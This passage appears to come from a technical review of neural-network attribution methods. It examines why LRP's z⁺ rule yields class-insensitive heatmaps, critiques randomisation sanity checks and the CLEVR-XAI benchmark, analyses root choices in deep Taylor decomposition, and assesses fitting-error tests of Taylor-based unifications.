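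Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector $r$ gives a multiple of $c$, so the later layers and the choice of class can change only the overall size and sign of the map. Software usually normalises the map before displaying it, which removes the differences in size.

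The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Columns without negative entries are orthogonal only if the two neurons pass relevance to entirely different neurons below. This is common in convolutional layers, where distant neurons receive input from different patches, so the maps converge more slowly across the whole image than in fully connected layers. With filters that cover a single location, the maps converge only within each location.

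Real networks also have a limited number of layers, and the theorem does not determine how close their matrix products come to rank one. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes, treating each filter as covering a single location. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's precision.

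The theorem covers every rule whose shares are never negative, including the w² and z^B rules. The αβ rule with $\beta > 0$ has negative shares, so its behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

### Measuring the convergence

To measure how far real networks converge, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and passed it back towards the input. They repeated this with different random numbers and computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If this measure, which they call cosine similarity convergence, is close to 1, the starting values made almost no difference to the result.

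They applied the measure to a six-layer network for small colour photographs and to two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each network. Besides the methods already introduced, they tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from data what part of a neuron's input is signal, and RectGrad, a method related to guided backpropagation that keeps only the largest values.

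| Method | Similarity of maps from random starting values |
|---|---|
| z⁺ rule | among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even with six layers |
| αβ rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | reaches at least 0.99 |
| αβ rule, $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | converges less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50; noisier maps |
| PatternNet | among the fastest to converge |
| PatternAttribution | slower, but still exponential |
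| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | reaches at least 0.99 |
| Basic LRP rule | does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | does not converge |

The basic LRP rule avoids this convergence because it equals gradient × input in these networks, and the gradient's matrices contain entries of both signs. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights let each kind influence the other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, the positive and negative contributions became two separate chains of matrices, and DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z⁺ rule. The ablation is good evidence for their explanation because it changed only the part of the method that, in their theory, prevents convergence.

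They also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the network and the image stay the same and only the class being explained changes.

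In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine measure separately at each location. A value of 1 there means that the relevance at a given location always has the same pattern across channels, but the later layers could still make one location much more relevant than another. This limitation matters for both the CLEVR-XAI dispute and mixed rules.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. No one knows what the correct map looks like, so it is easy to blame the network when a map looks strange. Most test images contain one main object, and a map that highlights this object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. In some applications the problem may do little harm. For example, local features in a brain scan can be enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and the scan doesn't contain several objects that could be confused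 with each other.

### Testing maps by randomising the network

Sixt and colleagues built on a test proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The test requires no theory of the propagation rule. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

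In the main version, they randomised the output layer first and then worked down until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They used Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. At each step they compared the new map with the original using SSIM, rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, and a comparison of edge patterns.

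In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its attribution maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the correlation took account of the attributions' signs. Without signs it stayed high, but with signs it fell to zero almost immediately. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the bird even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such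 maps to the output of an edge detector, which can also seem to explain a classification although it uses no trained model.

They did not test the z⁺ rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and its maps stayed nearly the same even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers. They also found that a bug in the earlier implementation of guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical when early layers were randomised. After they fixed the bug, the map still did not change when they randomised the last layer, so the method still failed.

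### How the randomisation test can mislead

Several of the researchers who introduced LRP objected to this use of the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly when the network is randomised. But blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image lowered the network's prediction substantially faster when the scores came from these methods than when they came from the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients.

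One of their objections is that the similarity measures favor noise. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance of the two maps, so two unrelated maps score close to zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect result, although its maps would explain nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an advantage. The gradient's large change in the panda experiment is ambiguous for the same reason. But noise can only make maps less similar, so it cannot explain why the z⁺ maps for two classes are almost identical.

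The other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lawn, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should give it no relevance before or after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep making large contributions. Binder and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that a group of small activations outweighs a group of large ones when the weights above them are random. The probability is at most about 3% if the groups are the same size and the large activations are at least ten times the small ones.

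Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, as it should when the output changes so little.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This limit is fair, but most of the case against the z⁺ rule still holds, because the comparison between classes involves no random weights. A faithful map of the features that all classes share would still have to show how the classes differ.

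Others had already questioned the test. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the results depend on the data, and proposed tasks designed for testing saliency maps. In one, each image contains several objects, and separate networks learn to name either the digit or the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label and differ from a random network's map. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version. But networks trained on different tasks can differ in every layer, so a method that reflects only the early layers could pass too.

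Binder and colleagues suggest repairing the test either by measuring changes only at features that the unrandomised layers respond to or by leaving out the part of the map that passes through skip connections. They admit that both repairs are hard to define formally or need tailoring to each type of network, so the test would lose its generality.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the original test to an image classifier, and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That inference is too strong, because random noise would give the same low similarity.

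### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Better evidence would come from a task where the relevant part of the image is known. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built one from computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a mask marks the pixels of the object that the question is about. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

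They scored each method by the share of its relevance inside the mask (mass accuracy) and by the share of the mask that its top-ranked pixels cover (rank accuracy). For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
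| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The LRP version in the table uses the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer, so according to Sixt and colleagues it should have failed. Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation tests, came last. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the benchmark itself, so the scores are somewhat inflated, but LRP's lead over the gradient is too large for that to matter much.

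Arras and colleagues suggest that the convergence might only become a problem in very deep networks, since theirs had only 12 layers. This is hard to reconcile with the z⁺ rule's near-perfect convergence in a six-layer network. They also note that LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network was very confident. This is consistent with the map following the prediction, but an unobstructed, easily recognised object could improve both the confidence and the map.

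Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to almost the same accuracy and made a comparison missing from the benchmark. For 1,000 cases, they computed the z⁺ map for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same kind, and for a different question about the same image. The maps for the correct and wrong answers looked the same, while the map for the different question highlighted other regions.

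The design of the network explains both results. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8 × 8 grid of locations. The network then forms all pairs of locations, attaches an encoding of the question to each pair, and processes the pairs in further layers. The question therefore enters just above the convolutional layers. Locations that match it produce larger activations and receive larger shares of relevance, regardless of the relevance arriving from the layers above. The network chooses its answer only in the last layers, and the averaging has mostly removed their influence.

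So the z⁺ map can highlight the object that the question is about without reflecting the answer. The benchmark can't detect this, because its mask is the same for every answer. To explain why the network answered "sphere", the maps for "sphere" and "cube" must differ at least in sign, even if the evidence for one and against the other lies in the same object. Sixt and Landgraf add that the z⁺ map would not reveal a change to the final layers that made the network answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

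### How much mixed rules repair

Defenders of LRP can point to mixed rules, which use the z⁺ or αβ rule only in the convolutional layers and separate classes better. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the later layers of VGG-16, the maps from these mixed rules changed, because the basic rule in the fully connected layers does not converge.

The repair is coarse, however, because convergence starts again where the backward pass enters the convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the layers above it can make each of the 64 regions brighter or darker, but the detail within a region is practically fixed. A mixed map can therefore show that the network's score for "cat" depends on the left side of the picture, where the cat is, but it is much less reliable as evidence that the score depends more on the ears than on the fur next to them.

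Two other proposals use subtraction to increase the difference between classes. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one, and contrastive excitation backpropagation does something similar in the final layer. Sixt and colleagues found that neither removes the convergence further down the network. Subtracting two nearly identical maps leaves only the small difference between them, which can look informative once rescaled.

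How much a mixture helps also depends on the network. ResNet-50 has a single fully connected layer, preceded by a step that averages each channel over the whole image. This step gives every location the same gradient, so the basic rule at the top can't favour one region through this step. The last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found that the mixed rule did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50. On CLEVR-XAI, which uses masks to score whether an attribution finds the right object, using the ε rule in the last three layers gave results equal to or slightly worse than the z⁺ rule alone.

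## Whether layer-by-layer expansions add up to an expansion of the output

Even if each neuron's expansion in deep Taylor decomposition is exact, the final scores may not be an expansion of the output, as the running example shows.

### No single root point gives the z⁺ scores

At the input $(2, 1)$, the z⁺ rule gives the scores $(4, 1)$. It uses the root $(1, 1)$ for $h_1$ and the root $(0, 0)$ for $h_2$. A single first-order expansion of the output around a root $\tilde{x}$ would give each feature its partial derivative times its distance from the root. With the input's gradient of $(3, -1)$, this produces the z⁺ scores only if

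$$3\,(2 - \tilde{x}_1) = 4, \qquad -1\,(1 - \tilde{x}_2) = 1,$$

so the root would have to be $(2/3, 2)$. The formula for the input's linear region, $3x_1 - x_2$, is indeed zero there. But the point lies outside that region. $x_1 - x_2$ is negative, so $h_1$ is off and the network's output is 8/3.

The gradients of the other regions don't produce the z⁺ scores either. A gradient of $(1, 1)$ would need the root $(-2, 0)$, where both neurons are off. A gradient of $(2, -2)$ would need the root $(0, 1.5)$, where the gradient is $(1, 1)$. In the last region the gradient is zero, so all scores would be zero. The z⁺ scores are therefore not a first-order expansion of this output around any point.

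Both neuron expansions are still exact, but the relevance that $h_1$ passes back describes a move to the input from $(1, 1)$, and the relevance from $h_2$ describes one from $(0, 0)$. Adding the two relevances therefore mixes comparisons with two different reference inputs. The basic rule avoids this because both of its roots are $(0, 0)$, and its scores are those of a single expansion.

### Where the roots may lie

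Sixt and Landgraf asked whether the recursion itself causes such problems, whichever rule someone uses. People had been citing the theory as a reason to trust the maps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview in which Holzinger and colleagues praise LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact if the root lies in the input's linear region or on its edge. In a deep network that region can be tiny, which leaves little room for a root of the whole output. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time gives the roots no more room. Their proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and so has the same linear regions, and works down. Each step builds the new relevance from slopes of the relevance above, and these slopes must be the same at the root as at the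 actual activations. Any boundary that limits the roots in one layer therefore also limits them in the layer below.

This result applies to all the relevances in a layer taken together. A single neuron's relevance can be linear over a larger area. In the running example, the relevance of $h_1$ is linear wherever $x_1 > x_2$, including points where $h_2$ is off.

The training-free version of deep Taylor decomposition does nothing to keep roots in the right region, so other neurons may switch on or off between the input and the root. Sixt and Landgraf add that the constant it assumes in each neuron's relevance can't hold for every input, since a different input can produce a completely different output. The constant can hold locally, but only if the root stays close enough to the input. If the root leaves the region, the expansion may still be exact for the simplified relevance, which keeps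 the constant fixed, but it no longer describes how the network's own relevance changes.

Montavon and colleagues required biases at or below zero, partly so that the origin would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf show that expanding around this root can still give the wrong output. For example, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs 0 at the origin and 2 at $x = 3$. Its slope at the origin is 0, so an expansion around the origin gives 0 at $x = 3$. Expanding around $x = 1$, the root on the edge of the active region, gives the correct value of $1 \cdot (3 - 1) = 2$.

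### Roots that stay fixed

The next result concerns roots that don't move when the activations change slightly. A neuron's relevance is then a slope times the distance between its activation and a fixed root. The slope is constant within the linear region, and the distance grows at the same rate as the activation. Differentiating the relevance therefore just returns the slope. Repeating this through the layers multiplies weights and slopes exactly as the chain rule does, so the ordinary gradient reaches the inputs:

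$$R_i(x) = R_i(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If the root is zero and has zero relevance, this is gradient × input, so the known result for the basic LRP rule is a special case of a more general result.

In this formula, all the neurons of a layer share a root. If each neuron has its own root, the gradient still passes through the network unchanged, but the last step multiplies each neuron's part of the gradient by the input's distance from that neuron's root. In the running example, the z⁺ roots give $2 \cdot (2 - 1) + 1 \cdot (2 - 0) = 4$ for $x_1$ and $-2 \cdot (1 - 1) + 1 \cdot (1 - 0) = 1$ for $x_2$. So the z⁺ rule differs from gradient × input here only because it uses different roots for the two neurons.

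Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots a sensible choice, because one root could be found for each linear region and reused for every input there. But the gradient jumps at the boundary between two regions, and the root may jump too. The scores can then jump between nearly identical inputs, an instability that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to prevent.

### Roots that move with the input

The roots of the z⁺ rule generally do move. For $h_1$ in the running example, the root is $(x_2, x_2)$, so it shifts whenever $x_2$ changes. In a deeper network, this movement affects the scores in the layers below. If a root moves, the distance between activation and root no longer grows at the same rate as the activation. For a single neuron with activation $a$ and root $\tilde{a}(a)$, the slope of the relevance becomes

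$$\frac{dR}{da} = (\text{slope of the relevance above}) \cdot \left(1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}}{da}\right).$$

A network with one neuron per layer is enough to see the effect. Let $a = \text{ReLU}(x)$ and $y = \text{ReLU}(a)$, with the input $x = 4$, so that all three values are 4. Suppose the root for $a$ is 2 and the root for $x$ is 3. The relevance of $a$ is then $4 - 2 = 2$. The score of $x$ is the slope of this relevance times $4 - 3 = 1$, and it depends on how the root for $a$ would move:

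| Root for $a$ | Its value at $a = 4$ | Relevance of $a$ | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | 2 | $a - 2$ | 1 |
| $a/2$ | 2 | $a/2$ | 0.5 |
| $1.5a - 4$ | 2 | $4 - 0.5a$ | −0.5 |

The score changes sign between rows, even though the network, the input and both root points are the same in every row. Requiring the output to be zero at the root would leave no freedom in choosing the root for $a$ in this small example, because it would have to be 0. With two or more inputs, the points where a neuron's sum is zero form a line or a surface, and the root can still be moved along it.

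Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. They object to using the Taylor theorem as a reason to believe a map, because a different choice of roots would support a different map equally well. The z⁺ rule still doesn't return arbitrary maps, since its search direction is fixed in advance. They contrast deep Taylor decomposition with the Shapley value, which is the only division that satisfies four stated axioms. No comparable set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, an early presentation of the method, describes building it gradually, starting from a decomposition that seems right for single neurons, then restricting the inputs and adding layers while departing from the original as little as possible.

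Knowledge about the data can narrow the choice. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that the search direction should be based on a model of how the data arise rather than on the range of values the inputs can take. Each rule then rests on an assumption about which part of the input is signal. Researchers can test that assumption, but it doesn't come from Taylor's theorem.

### Smooth activation functions

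Another possible remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus. The network then has no linear regions, so a root could lie anywhere. But the slope of a smooth network varies with the input. When the relevance in one layer is a slope times a distance, differentiating it for the next layer also brings in the derivative of the slope. The layer after that differentiates the result again.

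Sixt and Landgraf show that chaining expansions through a network with $n$ layers involves derivatives up to order $n$, and they consider it unclear how such chains behave. Making softplus more like the ReLU aggravates the problem, because at sharpness $s$ its second derivative peaks at $s/4$ and each further order contributes another factor of $s$. A first-order expansion around a distant root may also be inaccurate, so the method might need many more terms at every layer.

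### How often roots leave the region

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the training-free rules meet the condition on the roots. They built a network with ten inputs, three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1. For each input, they computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

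With the γ rule at $\gamma = 1$, the gradients at the root and at the original input were equal for 38.70% of the roots, although the theory requires 100%. The basic, w² and z⁺ rules were also below 100%. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to be in the same region, so the share of the γ rule's roots in the same region as the input could be even lower. In 13.85% of cases, the γ rule's root had the same output as the original input. Moving to such a root removes none of the output, so the root cannot help to explain it.

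Sixt and Landgraf could use an untrained network because a single counterexample refutes the claim that the roots always lie where the theory requires them. Their counterexample doesn't show how often the claim fails in a trained image classifier. They expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but that growth is a worst case.

An implementation detail may also have lowered the percentages. In the derivation, the search stops when a neuron's sum reaches zero. In the published pseudocode, it stops when the sum has fallen by the neuron's relevance, which is the same distance only if the constant in the relevance is 1. In the running example, $h_1$ has a sum of 1 and a relevance of 2, so the pseudocode would put its z⁺ root at $(0, 1)$, where $h_1$ is off, instead of at $(1, 1)$. Some roots that failed the test might therefore have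 passed at the distance used in the derivation. This detail does not affect the theorems or the input scores, which matched those of Captum, a widely used attribution library, to within $10^{-8}$.

### One function, two sets of scores

Checking for implementation invariance directly tests whether layer-by-layer scores describe the output, because networks that compute the same function have the same Taylor expansion around any given point.

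*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to AttnLRP's rule of splitting products equally. Its example is $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If a network computes $x_1 x_2$ first and then multiplies by $x_3$, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which it splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network computes $x_2 x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 instead of 6.

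| Method | $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting | 6, 6, 12 | 12, 6, 6 |
| Gradient × input | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Occlusion | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley value, zero baseline | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

For gradient × input, the slope in $x_1$ is $3 \cdot 4 = 12$, and multiplying by 2 gives 24. The other two features also get 24. Occlusion gives each feature 24 as well, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. With a zero baseline, the output consists of one interaction in which each feature has degree 1, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature a third of the output, which is 8.

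Equal splitting halves the relevance at every multiplication on the way back, so a feature's score depends on the order of the calculation. It is 24 divided by 2 once for each multiplication the feature passes through. Grouping $x_1$ with $x_3$ first would give 12 to $x_2$, and the average over all three groupings is 8 for each feature. Invariance to the order isn't enough to make a method satisfactory, though. Gradient × input and occlusion are invariant, but each gives scores that add up to 72, three times the output, while the scores from equal splitting add up to 24.

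Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models, multiplies three matrices, called queries, keys and values. The result is the same whichever pair is multiplied first, so the order is a design choice. You et al. confirmed on small linear-attention networks that the two orders lead to different attribution scores. Ordinary attention applies a softmax function between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping, so the example is only indirect evidence about standard language models. Earlier counterexamples involved ReLUs and batch normalisation, a rescaling step that can often be merged into a neighbouring layer without changing the output.

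### When the layers are what someone wants to explain

Defenders of a layer-wise account can reply that implementation invariance is the wrong requirement. Two networks may compute the same function in different ways, and someone who wants to repair or shrink one of them needs to know how that network computes it. In the example above, only the first network has a neuron whose value is $x_1 x_2$. An explanation based only on inputs and outputs would be the same for both networks, so an engineer couldn't use it to find out which one has that neuron.

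This is a good argument for recording how relevance passes through the hidden neurons, but a weaker defence of the input scores. Input $x_3$ gets 12 because it entered the calculation last, though someone reading a heatmap would probably think it mattered twice as much as $x_1$. Splitting the relevance equally between the two factors is also a convention, since both are necessary for the product and the network's arithmetic doesn't assign half of the result to each.

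Conservation alone doesn't determine how relevance is divided, so a layer-wise method needs another justification for the shares it assigns. Several proposals from 2026 base that justification on something other than Taylor's theorem.

### Foundations other than Taylor's theorem

Two of these proposals describe relevance in terms of probability. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) treats it like a joint probability over paths that visit one neuron in each layer. The measure has the Markov property, which here means that the share a neuron passes down depends on that neuron and not on how the relevance reached it from above. For the z⁺ rule, whose shares are never negative, the backward pass is an ordinary Markov chain, a random walk from the output towards the inputs. After enough steps, a well-mixed random walk retains almost no trace of where it began, which explains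 the class-insensitive maps that Sixt and colleagues found but doesn't prevent them.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) instead presents propagation as the solution of an optimisation problem. Relevance flows through the active neurons, subject to a conservation constraint. Among the flows that meet this constraint, the method selects the one that differs least from a reference flow, as measured by relative entropy. The selected flow has a relative entropy of zero, so it has the same shares as the reference. The optimisation makes the assumptions explicit, but the user still has to choose a propagation rule by choosing the reference.

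*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses game theory, with two players tracing a path back from the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and stopping is the best move if the neuron is off. If the player continues, the path follows one of the neuron's weights, chosen at random with probability proportional to its absolute value. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each step multiplies the path's value by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights.

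In the running example, the output has weights of 2 and 1, so the path goes to $h_1$ with probability 2/3 and to $h_2$ with probability 1/3, and its value is multiplied by 3. From either neuron, it goes to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with equal probability, and its value is multiplied by 2. Paths to $x_1$ contribute 3 to the expected value, all on the first player's turn. Paths to $x_2$ contribute 1 on the first player's turn and 2 on the opponent's. Subtracting the opponent's values gives the gradient, $(3, -1)$.

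In a second game, the players choose the route themselves and receive a bonus for varying their choices. If the bonus has strength $\tau$, the best strategy at the input layer takes each route with a probability proportional to

$$|x_i w_{ij}|^{1/\tau},$$

with positive and negative contributions handled separately. At $\tau = 1$ this gives exactly the shares of the αβ rule. The two contributions to $h_2$, 2 and 1, then receive 2/3 and 1/3 of its relevance, whereas at $\tau = 0.5$ they would receive 4/5 and 1/5.

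The game gives a reason for making shares proportional to activation times weight, which Bach and colleagues had left open. It also covers the αβ rules with negative shares, for which deep Taylor decomposition has no derivation. But the result depends on setting $\tau$ to 1, and the network determines neither that value nor a root point. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges this limit and calls the games "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities". With $\tau = 0.4$ and some other adjustments, the method placed its scores on the labelled object in photographs better than any competing method tested on the same vision transformer. Established LRP rules did better when the researchers removed high-scoring pixels and measured the effect on the prediction.

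With the game, researchers can also compare two calculations without comparing their heatmaps. *Playing the Network Backward* measures how far apart the calculations' path distributions are with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. When the researchers randomised a network's layers from the output downwards, this distance rose at the first randomised layer and then stayed near its value for two entirely random networks. The heatmaps changed much less. On the vision transformer, the αβ map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original after every layer had been randomised.

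This supports a limited form of the layer-wise reply. The backward paths depend on the later layers, but much of that dependence disappears when the method adds up the paths that end at each pixel. The result is not very surprising, since the path probabilities are computed from the weights that the test randomises. A person also can't read the paths directly, because a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons can have a billion paths between one input and the output.

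## What fitting error tests

Deng and colleagues also checked their Taylor formulas on trained models. For each method, they computed the scores that its formula predicts and compared them with the scores that the method returns. The fitting error is the relative distance between the two, averaged over inputs:

$$E = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\lVert a(x) - a^*(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert a^*(x)\rVert_2}\right] \times 100\%$$

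Here $a(x)$ is the list of predicted scores for the input $x$, and $a^*(x)$ is the list that the method returns. The double bars denote a list's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An error of 0% means that the formula reproduces every score, while a formula that predicted zero for every feature would have an error of 100%.

### A worked example

The study-room model is $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$. With all three objects in the picture and a baseline of zero, occlusion gives the book a score of 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. The full Taylor formula for occlusion predicts the same scores.

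Now suppose we leave out all terms above second order, as Deng and colleagues had to do on real networks. The interaction of the three objects is a third-order term, so it disappears and the formula predicts $(3, 0, 0)$. Each score is off by 2, and the fitting error is

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2}}{\sqrt{5^2 + 2^2 + 2^2}} = \frac{3.46}{5.74} \approx 60\%.$$

The formula for occlusion is correct in this case, so the whole error comes from the missing term.

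Moving the baseline closer to the input removes almost all of the error. If the variables can take any value between 0 and 1 and the baseline is 0.9 for each, occlusion returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$ and the shortened formula predicts $(0.498, 0.198, 0.198)$, an error of 0.6%. The baseline is ten times closer and the error is a hundred times smaller, because the missing term shrinks with the cube of the distance while the scores shrink only in proportion to it. But the output at this baseline is 4.16, so the scores now explain a change of only 0.84 instead of 5.

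### The 2023 experiment

Deng and colleagues used two models trained on MNIST digits. One was a second-order polynomial, $\sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij} x_i x_j$. The other was a three-layer fully connected network with sigmoid activations. With 784 pixels, a Taylor expansion has 307,720 second-order terms and over 80 million third-order terms, so they computed only the first two orders. For the baseline, they added random Gaussian noise to the input image. They tested seven of the fourteen methods:

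| Method | Polynomial | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion-patch, 2 × 2 pixels | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

In theory, all errors on the polynomial should be zero because it has no terms above second order. Deng and colleagues say the two small exceptions come from the numerical integration that Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients require. They conclude that the formulas fit the methods well.

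For the polynomial, this is a useful check on the algebra and the code. The sigmoid network is a weaker test of the individual formulas, because those for Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are identical up to second order. Integrated Gradients divides an interaction by degree and the Shapley value divides it equally, but both split a second-order interaction in half because it is always a product of two features. The methods start to differ at third order. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives an example with only higher-order terms, where Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 1,593 and the Shapley value gives it 1,087. Swapping the two formulas in Deng and colleagues' experiment would have left the errors unchanged, so the experiment can't confirm the division by degree that distinguishes Integrated Gradients in their framework.

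### The 2020 version of the test

In 2020, Deng and colleagues expanded the output around the input instead of the baseline. They used 3,000 MNIST images and included a third model, a three-layer convolutional network with sigmoid activations.

| Method | Polynomial | Sigmoid network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.05% | 13.17% |
| Occlusion-patch, 2 × 2 pixels | 0 | 0.35% | 21.22% |
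| Occlusion-patch, 4 × 4 pixels | 0 | 2.00% | 35.93% |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 0 | 2.35% | 32.76% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 3.50% | 40.29% |

They attribute the large errors to the missing higher-order terms. The second-order expansion's average error was 42% of the change in output on the convolutional network and 8.4% on the fully connected one. For Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network, this approximation error had a correlation of 0.72 with the fitting error.

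The order of the rows supports their explanation. Occlusion changes one pixel at a time, the two patch versions change 4 and 16 pixels, and Integrated Gradients changes the whole image. The errors rise in that order on both networks. A method that moves further from the point of expansion depends more on the terms the formula leaves out.

The 2023 experiment did not include the convolutional network, so its low errors don't mean the problem went away. The two versions' percentages may not be comparable either. As printed, the 2020 formula divides squared distances, which would make 40.29% equivalent to a relative distance of about 63%. But both versions report 0.12% for Integrated Gradients on the polynomial, so the squares may be a notation error.

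Fitting error is a poor way to rank methods. Integrated Gradients had the largest error on the sigmoid network in the 2020 version and the smallest apart from gradient × input in the 2023 version, although it divides the terms in the same way in both.

### Checking a formula and checking a method

A low fitting error shows that a formula describes a method, but not that the method describes the model. Suppose a method always credits the lamp with the entire output. In the study-room example, it returns $(0, 0, 5)$. The formula "the lamp receives every effect in full" predicts exactly these scores, so the fitting error is zero, but the explanation is useless.

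The 2023 results contain milder cases. On the polynomial, Gradient × input, occlusion, Occlusion-patch and Prediction Difference all have a fitting error of zero, although each violates at least one of Deng and colleagues' three principles of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients satisfy all three principles, but they are the only methods with a nonzero error on the polynomial.

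Methods can also contradict each other and still fit their own formulas perfectly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even if all six methods had low fitting errors, a user could not have determined from those errors which explanation to believe.

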